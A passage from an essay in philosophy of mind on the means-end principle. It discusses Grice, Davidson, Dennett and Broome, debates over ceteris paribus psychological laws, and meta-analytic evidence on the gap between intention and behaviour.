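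This is how he hopes to exclude a law of wishful thinking, which states that the more a person wants something to be true, the more likely she is to believe it. Such a law may hold of humans, but nobody would use it to explain what belief is. A squarrel that obeyed it would become more confident that a hollow tree was full of nuts as it got hungrier, and might spend its last strength climbing an empty one. The genitor has no obvious reason to build such a creature, but he does have a reason to build one that climbs when it wills food and judges that climbing is the only way to get it. After-images are probably a side effect of how the genitor makes eyes, which would explain why we feel no ambivalence about the law about them.

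Considering survival may not separate the laws so neatly, however. In "The Evolution of Misbelief" (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett argued that a tendency to think a little too well of oneself and one's prospects may have helped our ancestors survive. If they are right, the genitor would install some wishful thinking, and by Grice's test wishful thinking would help to define belief. Grice could reply that overconfidence helps only creatures that already act on their beliefs, so the law about acting on beliefs comes first. That seems right, but we can ask which laws depend on which without imagining a genitor.

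The designer adds the idea of a specification, which a creature can fail to meet. A thermostat with a loose wire is still a thermostat, though a faulty one. Similarly, Ana could be a creature that wills her ends but is not working as designed tonight.

It may seem odd to apply a specification for survival to somebody trying to pass an exam. Grice suggests, more speculatively, that sufficiently intelligent creatures could ask how they would have designed themselves, and would give the same answer as the genitor. They could then ask why they should go on surviving, decide which ends were worth pursuing, and write a manual of conduct, which Grice calls an "Immanuel" in honour of Kant. In this way, a law that merely describes Toby could become a standard that rational creatures accept for themselves.

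The genitor also helps Grice with the objection that people know their own minds without theorising about their behaviour. Suppose the genitor wants to build creatures that can suppress their own desires. Such a creature can't discover a desire by watching itself act on it, because by then it is too late to suppress it. So the genitor arranges that, other things being equal, a creature that wills something judges that it does, and a creature that judges that it wills something does will it. Given these laws, when Ana says that she wants above all to pass, her remark is good evidence about her will. She could still be wrong, because Grice allows exceptions to both laws, such as self-deception.

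### Ideal states and deeming

In "Meaning Revisited" (1982), Grice used the notion of an ideal to defend his theory of meaning. According to the theory, when Ben tells a stranger that the tunnel is closed, he intends her to believe it, to recognise that he intends this, and to believe him partly because she recognises his intention. Speakers rarely seem to think anything so elaborate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Grice, he answers that the theory describes the optimal state for communicating something. Speakers seldom if ever reach this state, but we often treat them as if they had, particularly when we need to justify believing what they tell us.

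Thompson, in *Grades of meaning*, takes this idea further. Schiffer had objected that the theory needs extra conditions which no human mind could satisfy. Thompson accepts this but thinks it counts in the theory's favour, because meaning is best understood as an ideal limit that nobody reaches. Grice explained reasoning in a similar way. He first explained what good reasoning is, and then counted anything close enough to it as reasoning.

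In "Meaning Revisited" Grice also speaks of deeming. He tells a story about an Oxford college that forbade dogs and got round its own rule by deeming a dog to be a cat, and he suspects that we do a lot of deeming. He is discussing what speakers mean and does not say that we deem people to will their ends, but the idea is easy to extend. A person who fully met the ideal would will every means she believed indispensable to her ends. We deem Ana to will to pass because she comes fairly close to this ideal and we have reason to treat her as if she met it.

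The college's decision to call the dog a cat affected where it could live, but not whether it barked. Similarly, if Ana wills to pass only because we have decided to treat her that way, her will can't explain why she set two alarms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests an answer for the case of meaning. We can explain what people do by treating them as if they had reasoned, provided that they reliably do what they would have done if they had reasoned with enough time and attention. Ana, too, usually wills the means to her ends without deliberating, and they are usually the means she would have chosen if she had deliberated. That is a fact about her, which nobody could make true just by deciding it. So deeming her to will the end is closer to slightly idealizing how she thinks and acts than to calling a dog a cat.

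### Can folk psychology justify itself?

Even if Ana comes close to the ideal, someone might ask why we should judge her by it. Near the end of his address, Grice imagines an opponent, the eliminator, who expects physiology to explain our movements much better than beliefs and desires can. The eliminator concludes that we should stop ascribing beliefs and desires, because our only reason to think such ascriptions true was that they helped to explain what we do.

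Grice first replies that physiologists and ordinary people may be explaining different things. Physiologists explain movements, whereas we usually want to explain behaviour. A man with a club who walks towards Ben may be merely approaching him or may be attacking him, and the difference may depend on what the man has in mind, not on how he moves his legs.

Grice also thinks that prediction is not our only reason for ascribing states of mind. He imagines a neurophysiologist who tells his wife that he will no longer need to understand her thoughts and feelings, because he can now trace each of her movements to a condition of her cortex. Grice suspects that she would decline if the neurophysiologist then invited her to dinner and asked to bring his instruments.

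Grice's most ambitious reply is that we can ask whether one kind of explanation is better than another only from within folk psychology, because anyone who asks is weighing reasons and deciding what to believe. Folk psychology therefore "contains the materials needed to justify its own entrenchment", while its rivals give us no basis for justifying anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, for Grice, everyday psychology specifies how we ought to think and act, even though it may not describe exactly how we do.

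Churchland parodied this kind of argument. Suppose someone denies that living things contain a vital spirit, and a believer in vital spirits answers that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and his words meaningless. The answer begs the question, because it assumes the theory of life that the speaker rejects. Grice may likewise be assuming that only creatures with beliefs and aims could evaluate anything. The parody is not quite fair to him, since we can describe being alive without mentioning vital spirits, whereas nobody has yet described evaluating reasons without mentioning something like belief. Even if Grice is right, he has shown only that people who weigh reasons must have beliefs and aims that mostly fit together, and such people might still sometimes fail to will the means to their ends.

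### Davidson on length and belief

Davidson argued for a related claim, that we can't ascribe beliefs and desires to a person at all unless we find her largely rational. His main argument is in "Mental Events" (1970) and "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), both in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson's model is the measurement of length. If rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Suppose we compare three rods in pairs and seem to find that A is longer than B, B than C, and C than A. We could say that the law is false, but then we could not assign lengths to the rods. We could say that our way of comparing them was wrong, but then it is unclear what we meant by "longer". Or we could say that the rods were not rigid. Davidson thinks that nothing forces us to choose one of these answers, and that we distort the theory of measurement if we insist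 that the law must be either analytic or synthetic. The law is one of several that together make up our idea of a rigid object with a length, and in that sense it is constitutive.

We had a similar choice with Ana, between giving up the principle and no longer attributing either the will or the belief to her. If the means-end principle is constitutive in Davidson's sense, our ambivalence about it is not surprising. We hold on to it because we could hardly ascribe aims to anyone without it, but no definition of "willing" is enough to make it true. Davidson's examples concern consistent beliefs and preferences, so applying his view to means and ends extends it. Grice, as a defender of analyticity, might not have welcomed this extension.

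Davidson thinks that belief depends on a wider pattern than length does. Suppose Ana said that her exam was tomorrow, but also that exams were a kind of bird and that tomorrow was a town in Kent. We would then have no reason to think that her belief was about an exam. So an interpreter has to find most of a person's beliefs reasonable before attributing a particular mistake to her. He writes that we look for a theory that makes the person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by our own standards.

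Davidson reports an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. They asked people to choose between pairs of options from a small set, and offered them the same pairs again in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that people could not remember their earlier choices, and nobody received a reward until the end. At first, some people chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. After six sessions, everyone was close to perfectly consistent. When they counted the option each person chose most often from a pair as her real preference, almost no inconsistencies remained, even with the early sessions included.

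Davidson concludes that it is easy to interpret people's choices as rational, and that we tend to dismiss the exceptions as lapses. But the experiment does not decide between his view and the view that people had stable preferences all along, and that repeated choices merely averaged out the noise. If the second view is right, the experimenters discovered a contingent fact about people, and did not need to assume that people were rational.

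Davidson also argues that if rationality is constitutive of belief, there can be no strict laws connecting beliefs with physical states. In *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman illustrates this with the cerebroscope, an imaginary scanner that describes brains in any detail we like. Suppose that everyone we scan who believes that rhubarb is nourishing is in a certain brain state, and no one else is. Then we find the state in a woman who could not reasonably hold the belief, given everything else she thinks. According to Davidson, we should ascribe the brain state to her but not the belief. We ascribe beliefs partly by asking what it makes sense for a person to think, and physicists ask no such question when they ascribe physical states. So the correlation can't be a strict law, even if we never find an exception.

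Davidson uses this to argue that mental events such as decisions are physical events. Suppose that Ana's decision to see the film caused her legs to move. Davidson assumes that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them both. If no strict law mentions decisions, the law must be purely physical, and it can apply to her decision only if the decision has a physical description. Her decision is therefore a physical event, even though no physicist could explain it as a decision.

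### Dennett's intentional stance

In "True Believers" (1981) and other papers, Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do what would further its goals if its beliefs were true.

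On this view, the means-end principle is part of the method of prediction. According to Dennett, to be a believer is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of circumstances. In one of his examples, we hear a woman on the telephone ask her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home for dinner. We can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle in the neighbourhood could predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and our success would look like magic to him. Dennett thinks the Martian would have missed a real pattern in what people do.

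Grice, Davidson and Dennett all make rationality central to belief, but they disagree about what makes an ascription true. Suppose one of Ana's friends thinks she wills to pass and is being irrational tonight, while another thinks she only wishes to pass. Both can explain everything she has done, and they predict equally well what she will do next. Grice defined willing as being in some state that obeys certain laws, so he could say that one of the friends may still be wrong, depending on what state Ana is in. Davidson accepts that several theories may fit a person equally well and that there may be no objective grounds for choosing between them. Dennett too thinks that if two interpretations predict a person's behaviour equally well, there need be no further fact about which is right.

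They also disagree about how much an agent's inner workings matter. For Davidson, a belief and a desire explain an action only if they cause it in the right way. He imagines an Oedipus who is hurrying to kill his father when an old man blocks his path. Oedipus kills the old man to get past him, not knowing that the old man is his father. His desire to kill his father caused him to do exactly that, but he did not kill his father intentionally. Dennett can also distinguish this from an ordinary murder, since this Oedipus would have left the old man alone if the old man had stepped aside, but this distinction rests on the pattern of what Oedipus would do rather than on what happens inside him. Dennett expects that anything whose behaviour is rich enough to predict in this way will turn out to have inner states that represent the world, but he does not require us to find them before we call it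 a believer.

### What rationality requires

If we judge people by a standard, we need to know exactly what it demands. John Broome's formulation, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), is roughly this:

Rationality requires of you that (if you intend an end, and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you intend that means).

It matters that "rationality requires" is outside the brackets. Suppose that Ben intends to burn down his neighbour's shed and believes that he has to buy petrol to do it. If "rationality requires" were inside the brackets and applied only to intending the means, rationality would require Ben to intend to buy petrol. Broome's version implies only that Ben should not have that intention and that belief without intending to buy petrol, so he can also satisfy it by giving up his intention to burn down the shed.

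Critics such as Niko Kolodny object that this lets people satisfy the requirement in too many ways. Ana would satisfy it if she talked herself into believing that the exam would be easy, but that would hardly make her more rational. Broome can reply that she would then be violating a different requirement about what to believe.

With this formulation, we can separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

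- Rationality requires people to avoid the combination that Broome describes. If this is true, it is presumably necessary, and Ana is no evidence against it.
- People usually do avoid the combination. This is contingent, and if enough people were like Ana it would be false.
- Nobody could have beliefs and aims at all without usually avoiding it. Davidson and Dennett are committed to something like this, and if it is true it is necessary.

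This suggests another explanation of the ambivalence that Grice noticed. We may have the first or the third claim in mind when we treat the principle as necessary, and the second when we treat it as a law about how minds work. The third claim also helps with Finlay's worry that people cannot violate any means-end norm we could reasonably expect them to satisfy, because a person who usually wills the means can still fail to do so on a particular occasion.

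### How rational must a believer be?

The third claim is plausible only if real people manage what "usually" requires. Jackman argues that Davidson switches between two ideals. The robust ideal covers everything we think a rational person should do, such as keeping her beliefs consistent, drawing all their consequences and believing only what her evidence supports. Nobody meets this ideal, and human brains may lack the computing power to do so. So if the cerebroscope indicates that a woman believes rhubarb is nourishing, and this conflicts only with some remote consequence of her other beliefs, we have little reason not to attribute the belief to her. She may not have noticed the conflict.

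The minimal ideal includes only those inferences that all minds are disposed to make. We could not ascribe beliefs to somebody who failed to meet it. But this ideal is so modest that a functionalist can build it into his theory. Loar did this with fifteen constraints on how beliefs fit together. One is that a person who believes that neither of two things is true does not also believe that one of them is. The constraints do not require her to be good at inference or to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. Jackman reports that Loar, in *Mind and Meaning*, did not object to the idea that rationality is constitutive of belief and denied only that this was an obstacle to functionalism.

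Neither a robust nor a minimal ideal of rationality supports Davidson's argument against strict laws. We do not always have to adjust our ascriptions to fit a robust ideal. We do have to adjust them to fit a minimal one, but the readings of a cerebroscope that detected functional states would never conflict with it.

There may be an ideal in between. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak proposed that an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that would be appropriate for it, so no single inference is compulsory. This seems about right for means and ends. Ana can will to pass even if she fails to will the means tonight, but someone who never willed any means would not be willing any ends.

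Cherniak's proposal does not obviously help Davidson, though, because a functionalist can adopt it too, much as Lewis required only most of his platitudes to be true. Davidson's argument would still hold if John McDowell were right that no list of rules can capture what rationality demands, because then no functional theory could capture it either. But without that claim, rationality can be constitutive of belief even if there are strict laws about minds and brains. Grice's problem does not depend on whether such laws exist, so the third view can help with it even if Davidson is wrong about them.

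### The ghost and the thousand dollars

Even if we settle how coherent a person has to be, we may not have settled what she believes and wants. Suppose we say that Ana's only aim is to please a certain ghost, and that she believes the ghost wants her to do exactly what she does. She then takes the means to her end whether she goes to the cinema or stays at her desk. We could give the same account of anybody, whatever they did, so if we require only that people take what they believe to be the means to their ends, we can always find beliefs and ends that fit.

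Assigning numbers to beliefs and desires does not remove the difficulty. Davidson describes Ramsey's method for working out from people's choices how likely they think something is. Suppose we offer Ben two options. With the first, he gets a thousand dollars if it rains and a kick if it doesn't. The second swaps these outcomes. If he is indifferent between them, we conclude that he thinks rain is as likely as not. But suppose instead that he thinks there is only one chance in four of rain, and that everything that happens to him in the rain matters three times as much to him. Outcomes in the rain then have a weight of 1/4 × 3, or 3/4, and outcomes in dry weather have a weight of 3/4 × 1, which is also 3/4. So he is again indifferent. No other bet on the rain would distinguish the two accounts of him, because the difference in belief always cancels out the difference in desire.

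Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), and Robert Williams, in "Representational Scepticism" (2016), examined this problem. According to Schwarz's *Mental content and functional role*, they concluded that behaviour leaves too much open about what people believe and desire if we assume only that people are disposed to satisfy their desires in the light of their beliefs. Schwarz agrees that some things remain open. If Mary plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred, a duplicate of Mary on a distant planet might do the same to annoy a duplicate of Fred. Mary's dispositions to behave do not determine which of the two neighbours she has in mind.

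But Schwarz thinks we can learn something about a state's content from behaviour. A desire for coffee makes people do what they believe will get them coffee. No state could do this and have the content that horses can fly, because it would be neither a desire for coffee nor any attitude we could recognise towards flying horses. His point counts against defenders of the language of thought who treat a state's content as independent of its role. It doesn't help us get rid of the ghost, though, since the ghost account changes Ana's beliefs and desires together.

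To exclude the ghost, we need to ask more of people than coherence. Lewis thought we should also ascribe beliefs and desires that are reasonable to have. For example, nearly everything people do might fit either a desire for a long life or a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. We assume they have the first desire. Ana has no evidence for the ghost, and Ben has no reason to care three times as much about what happens to him in the rain. Schwarz thinks it is unclear how much these substantive constraints would leave undetermined.

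They could also determine too much, because people do have strange desires and believe things without evidence, as people with delusions do. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, which Jackman mentions as an alternative to Davidson's standard, is more forgiving. Under it, we ascribe to a person what a typical person would believe in her situation, mistakes included. Jackman thinks even this may be too strict, since we can understand people who miss inferences that any typical person would make. So such a constraint can be only one consideration among others when we compare accounts of a person.

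When we do compare accounts of what a person does, we sometimes reject the most coherent one. The ghost account of Ana's evening fits the means-end principle best, since on it she never fails to will a means. But anyone who knows her would rather say that she wants to pass, believes that she has to revise, and has gone to the cinema anyway.

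## Whether "other things being equal" saves the laws or empties them

Grice can describe Ana this way too, because his laws hold only ceteris paribus, or other things being equal, much as birds fly although penguins don't. He follows Aristotle, who distinguished what is necessarily so from what is so for the most part, and put human actions in the second group.

### Three laws for Ana

In Grice's system, a law of the form "A's are Z" can stand beside the law "A's which are B are not Z", and beside a further law that A's which are both B and C are Z after all. These laws do not contradict each other, because "A's are Z" does not mean that every A is Z. To see how this works, let an examinee be someone who wills to pass an exam and believes that revising tonight is indispensable to passing. We might then have:

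- The revision law: examinees will to revise tonight.
- The exhaustion law: examinees who are exhausted do not will to revise tonight.
- The warning law: exhausted examinees whose tutor has warned them that failing means leaving the course will to revise tonight.

If we reasoned from these laws in the ordinary way, we would contradict ourselves when Ana is exhausted, because the revision law would imply that she wills to revise and the exhaustion law would imply that she doesn't. Grice therefore restricts when we can infer "Ana is Z" from "A's are Z" and "Ana is an A". As a first approximation, he proposes that we must use the law with the most specific antecedent that the case satisfies.

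Suppose Ana is a well-rested examinee. Only the revision law fits her, so we may infer that she wills to revise. If she is exhausted, the revision law still fits her, but we may no longer draw its conclusion. Instead, we infer from the exhaustion law that she does not will to revise. If her tutor has also warned her, we have to use the warning law and infer that she does will to revise. Warning a rested Ana would make no difference, because the warning law covers only exhausted people.

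If Ana is exhausted and goes to the cinema, she is therefore not a counterexample to the revision law. She can will to pass and believe that she has to revise, yet not will to revise, while all three laws remain true.

The rule concerns the laws that Ana satisfies, whether or not we know she does. An observer who doesn't realise how tired she is will infer that she wills to revise and will have to withdraw the conclusion later. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because learning more can make us give up a conclusion. According to *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* (Fischer Servi, 2005), researchers in artificial intelligence began the study of this kind of reasoning.

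Grice's rule also needs supplementing. Suppose there is a law that examinees who have bet on their results will to revise, and that Ana is exhausted and has a bet with Ben on her results. Neither the exhaustion law nor the betting law is more specific than the other, so we can't infer whether Ana wills to revise until we have a law about examinees who are exhausted and have a bet.

### Knowing a law without knowing its exceptions

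Grice thinks that the laws of folk psychology will often leave open questions such as how exhausted Ana has to be. His example from professional psychology is the Yerkes-Dodson law. As he describes it, experimenters held rats back for varying periods before making them run underwater mazes, and found that a bell-shaped curve related the rats' ability to learn to their emotional stress. Nobody could measure stress or ability exactly enough to say which curve it was. So Grice thinks the experimenters claimed that there was a law of a certain kind, without really stating it. He calls such statements "law-allusive", and he expects the laws that define belief and will to be law-allusive too. Even Toby's laws are, since they mention going without food for "long enough".

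Grice sees two advantages in laws that allow exceptions. The first is that we can know a law without knowing everything that might interfere with it. Someone who has never thought about exhaustion can still know that examinees will to revise, just as a child can know that birds fly before hearing of penguins.

The other advantage is that a larger theory can include a smaller one and modify it without correcting it. A theory of squarrels might contain the law that a creature eats if it wills food and has food in front of it. People who are fasting do not obey this law, but a theory of human beings can keep it and add a law about fasting. This matters to Grice because he wants Toby and Ana to will things in the same sense, though Ana's mind is far more complicated. He suggests that a concept such as expecting may be defined by a series of theories, from one about animals that expect only food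 to one about people who expect a drought next summer.

If a series of modifications comes to an end, we can turn it into an ordinary universal law. For example, if nothing but exhaustion ever interfered with the revision law, and a warning always overcame exhaustion, we could write:

Every examinee who is not exhausted, or whose tutor has given a warning, wills to revise tonight.

If the series of exceptions never ends, there is no such law. Grice does not think we must assume that it ends. A determinist might believe that a single final theory explains everything, and would expect that theory to have no exception clauses. But someone might believe only that for everything that happens there is some theory that explains it, and this allows the exceptions to go on for ever.

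### The runner's excuses

Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, imagines someone who claims to be able to run a mile in four minutes. When she fails, she adds "except on this track", and when she fails again, "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". She soon turns out not to have committed herself to anything. We could protect the revision law in the same way. If Ana goes to the cinema when she is well rested, we add a law about examinees who have been looking forward to a film. If she stays at home and does nothing, we add one about examinees on rainy evenings. Grice's system includes a way to apply such laws but no test for when we are entitled to add one.

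The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents the problem as a dilemma, which Lange formulated and credited to Carl Hempel. If we read "people who will the end will the means" as a strict law, a single exception makes it false, and nobody can list all the exceptions. If we add "unless something interferes" and count anything that stops the law from holding as interference, it seems to mean only that people will the means unless they don't. That is true whatever people do, and the same clause would make "people who will the end whistle" true as well.

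Rupert (2007), in *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology*, begins such a list for a similar law, that a person who wants something will attempt what she believes is the most efficient way to get it. She won't if she thinks the attempt would have consequences she hates much more than she likes the goal, if she believes she is incapable of it, if she gets distracted, or if she has a sudden brain haemorrhage. Grice's principle needs a shorter list because it concerns willing rather than wanting. Someone who learns that she can pass only by betraying a friend, and who would hate that more than failing, can still want to pass but will probably stop willing it. Distraction and haemorrhages still belong on the list, and so does a failure to connect the aim with the belief about what it requires.

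Some laws with the same clause avoid the dilemma. "Other things being equal, drivers who have drunk more are more likely to have accidents" compares drivers who are alike in other respects. We can test it by randomly dividing volunteers into two groups, giving one group alcohol and putting both in a driving simulator. We don't need to know what else affects driving, because random division tends to spread those other factors evenly between the groups. But the means-end principle is about what Ana will do if nothing gets in the way, not how she compares with someone who cares less about passing, so we need to know what counts as getting in the way.

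### Fodor's completers

Fodor thought that the clause could be legitimate even if psychologists could never spell it out, because a neurologist might be able to explain exceptions that nobody can explain in terms of beliefs and desires. Fodor called a condition a completer if it and the physical realiser of a mental state are together sufficient for an effect, though neither is sufficient alone. In Ana's case, the completer might be a supply of some chemical in her brain and the absence of a haemorrhage. The revision law would be true because there is a completer that makes people with her will and belief will the means, and it would have exceptions because the completer is sometimes missing.

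In a debate published in *Mind* in 1991, Schiffer examined the proposal that such a law is true if every realiser of the mental state has a completer. As Fischer Servi explains, his objection relies on the functionalist's own claim that many different physical conditions can realise one state. Suppose that an unusual brain condition realises Carla's will to pass, and that nothing added to it would lead her to will to revise. Then the revision law is false, even if it holds for everyone else. Schiffer also rejected the suggestion that the law merely gives the probability that people will the means, because no single probability need fit every realiser. He concluded that there are no true psychological laws, though he allowed that it is useful to talk as if there were.

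Fodor replied that whether Carla's condition counts as willing to pass depends on the other laws about willing. If it has completers for many of them, so that it leads her to set alarms and turn down holidays, then she does will to pass, and her failure to will to revise is an exception compatible with the law. If it has completers for hardly any of them, she does not will to pass, and the law does not apply to her. This is close to Lewis's idea that a state can be the state of willing if most of the platitudes are true of it.

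Peter Mott objected that Fodor's reply lets in laws that nobody would accept, such as "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt". Thirst does not lead people to eat salt, so perhaps none of its realisers has a completer for this law. But they all have completers for other laws about thirst, such as that thirsty people look for water, and on Fodor's account that is enough. One can avoid this result by also requiring that sufficiently many realisers have completers for the law in question.

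Even then, completers are too easy to find. Gerhard Schurz pointed out that accounts like Fodor's make it a law that, other things being equal, a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo. The completer is a kangaroo standing to her right, along with good light and working eyes. The means-end principle can supply a similar example, the "law" that people who will to pass exams will to go to the cinema. Someone who wills to pass, and believes that passing requires a trip to the cinema, will normally will to go, though neither the will nor the belief would be enough alone. So the realiser of that belief, plus whatever else is needed, is a completer for the cinema law. The revision law presumably differs because its completer is usually present, but that is a claim about how often people will the means, which Fodor's definition doesn't require.

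We also have to decide what counts as part of a realiser. Suppose a certain brain condition makes people pursue the means to their ends only when they are not exhausted. If the realiser of willing is that condition alone, Ana still wills to pass when she is exhausted, and she is an exception to the law. If the realiser also includes not being exhausted, she has stopped willing to pass, and the law has no exception. The neurologist finds the same parts of Ana's brain working tonight in either case, so to say whether Ana wills to pass, she also needs to know which of those parts willing requires.

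None of this would make the revision law necessary in the sense that concerned Grice. Fodor, in a passage that Fenton-Glynn quotes, described laws with exceptions as a species of "nomological necessity". This is necessity given the laws of nature, which might have been different.

### Promising an explanation

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different test in 1995. They compared an exception clause to a cheque. Someone who asserts the revision law promises that whenever an examinee does not will to revise, something other than the law can explain why. The explanation must be independent, meaning that the interfering factor also explains something besides the failure. If Ana has slept for only six hours since Sunday, this may explain both why she is not revising and why she put salt in her coffee this morning. The runner's sunny Tuesdays explain nothing else, so her exception clause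 fails the test.

This fits how we ordinarily treat excuses, and it gives the revision law some content. It implies that whenever an examinee fails to will to revise, something explains why. But in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, Earman and Roberts (1999) argue that no existing account of exception clauses saves the laws from triviality. Their counterexample to Pietroski and Rey is the law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains both why it doesn't and why it bounces. The law therefore meets Pietroski and Rey's condition, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

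Fischer Servi gives a psychological example, the law that depressed people get cancer. A depressed man might not get cancer because he has a protein that stops tumours from growing new blood vessels, and the protein might also explain some disease of his arteries. The law then passes the test even if depression has no effect on cancer. Requiring that the interfering factor explain the failure only in combination with the person's mental state would exclude the protein. But it would also exclude a stroke that explains by itself why someone fails to pursue her goals, and we certainly want to count strokes as interference. Earman and Roberts consider requiring the factor to be relevant to the mental state, but reject this because they think nobody can say what relevance is.

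According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Schurz proved a more general result, that laws which meet Pietroski and Rey's conditions are almost empty because they claim little more than that whatever happens has a cause. If that is right, the test catches the runner but does not establish that willing the end has anything to do with willing the means. That connection needs separate evidence, for example that people revise more when they care more about passing.

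### Imperfect vacuums and gallant sailors

The means-end principle might describe an ideal case in which nothing disturbs the will, much as physicists describe what would happen in a vacuum or on a frictionless surface. Fischer Servi doubts that the comparison helps. Physicists can say how far a real surface is from a frictionless one, and can polish it to get closer. It is much less clear what it would mean for someone's will to pass to operate undisturbed. Must she have no other desires at all, not even a desire to wear a red hat, or only none that conflict with passing? And if an experimenter tried to remove the conflicting desires, how would he check that he had left everything else as it was?

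Another of Rupert's papers, *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces* (2008), suggests that the exceptions might belong to the laws about how psychological influences combine, rather than to the laws about each influence. When a magnet holds up a paper clip, gravity still pulls on the clip. The law of gravity has no exception here, because it concerns one force, and another law determines how forces combine. Rupert thinks that psychological laws can hold just as firmly, but that the laws of physics sometimes override the laws about how psychological influences combine. So Ana's will and belief may pull her towards revising throughout the film, though she never wills to revise. This description suits someone who keeps looking at her watch. But a physicist can measure the pull of gravity on the clip separately, with a spring balance, whereas we have to estimate the pull on Ana from the behaviour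 that it is supposed to explain.

An open list of exceptions may still have a definite meaning. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), Lange gives the example that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had distinguished himself by gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Nobody could complete this list, but we can tell that rescuing an admiral from drowning might belong on it and that having red hair does not. Lange argues that scientists acquire a similar understanding in their training. Economists ignore the possibility of a comet destroying all life on Earth before prices can fall, because comets interfere too rarely to matter for their purposes.

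People who use folk psychology seem to have this kind of understanding too. If someone says that Ana isn't revising because she is exhausted, or in a panic, or has just heard that her brother is in hospital, we accept the explanation and could give others like it. We would not accept that she isn't revising because it is Tuesday. This seems the best reply to the charge of triviality, since it explains how the law can rule something out before anyone has listed the exceptions. But it depends on our agreeing about which explanations are alike. If Ana is watching a very good film instead of revising, people who disagree about whether that is relevantly like having a brother in hospital will disagree about whether she is an exception to the law or a counterexample.

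Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that when scientists write "ceteris paribus", they are only pointing to some more respectable claim. In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, Kowalenko proposes to find that claim by replacing the clause with conditions taken from a statistical model. Scientists usually analyse their data with such a model, which includes the other factors they have measured. A researcher who recorded students' aims, sleep and anxiety could then report how aims were related to revising among students who had slept equally well and were equally anxious. This would be a good empirical claim, but it would not be the principle that Grice began with, because nobody needs a statistical model to know that whoever wills the end wills the means.

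### Which view needs the clause?

People who think the means-end principle is true by definition do not need an exception clause, since they can always reply that Ana only wishes to pass. If they include one, as Smedslund did in his theorem about trying, they need not worry that it makes the principle trivial.

If the principle is instead a standard by which we judge people rational, it needs no exceptions to be consistent with Ana's evening. Those who hold this view have to say how often believers must meet the standard, but they don't have to explain each failure.

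The clause matters most to Grice and Loar, because without it their definitions might leave Ana with no beliefs or aims. But if the clause makes the laws trivial, the definitions include too much. Suppose willing is whatever state, together with people's beliefs, leads them to will the means unless it doesn't. Then left-handedness would qualify, since it also leads people to will the means unless it doesn't. A trivial law cannot pick out a state, though it does no harm in a list of things we believe. So a functionalist needs a clause loose enough to include Ana and strict enough to exclude left-handedness. Lewis's requirement that most of the platitudes be true is one way to get this, because each platitude can then be a definite claim.

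The dilemma takes a special form when the clause concerns rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of the law that people attempt what they believe to be the best means to what they want, and explains that the clause requires the absence of any factors that cause irrational behaviour. We can understand this requirement in two ways. On the first, we can identify the factors, which might include lack of sleep, drinking and panic, without first checking whether people take the means to their ends. The law is then empirical, and if Ana goes to the cinema while rested, sober and calm, that is evidence against it. Psychologists can measure how often such people fail to do what they mean to do.

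Or perhaps a factor belongs on the list simply because it stops people from willing the means. The law is then that people will the means to their ends except when they are irrational in just this respect. That would be true even if everybody behaved like Ana every night. With this clause, the law is no longer empirical, but it isn't quite a standard either. "Bolts that meet the specification are eight millimetres wide" is true however many of the bolts in a box are too thin. It doesn't tell us how wide the bolts in the box are, and we have a reason to throw the thin ones away only if somebody needs bolts of that width. Similarly, to criticise Ana for going to the cinema, we need a reason why people ought to will the means to their ends, and we can't get one by adding exceptions to a law about what they do.

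## What human failures to take the means show

Psychologists have measured for decades how often people fail to do what they intend to do. Typically, a participant rates how strongly she agrees with a statement such as "I intend to exercise at least three times next week", and the researchers later find out what she did. If Ana had filled in such a questionnaire on the afternoon before her exam, her evening at the cinema would not have surprised them.

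### Intentions and behaviour

In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) describe a 2002 review by Sheeran that combined ten meta-analyses, which together pooled the results of 422 studies with 82,107 participants (the number of participants is from Prestwich 2015). The average correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53, so differences in intention accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in what people did.

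A correlation does not show that intentions cause behaviour, since fit people may both intend to exercise more and find it easier. In *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore analysed only experiments, 47 in all, in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions and compared their behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If both were normally distributed, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of people in the control groups, but did more than only about 64 per cent of them. The gap looks wider for physical activity. McDermott (2016) cites a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau in which treatments raised intentions by 0.45 standard deviations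 and activity by 0.15.

According to Sheeran and Webb, the gap between intention and action comes mainly from people who intend to act and don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers", and less from people who act without having intended to. They estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

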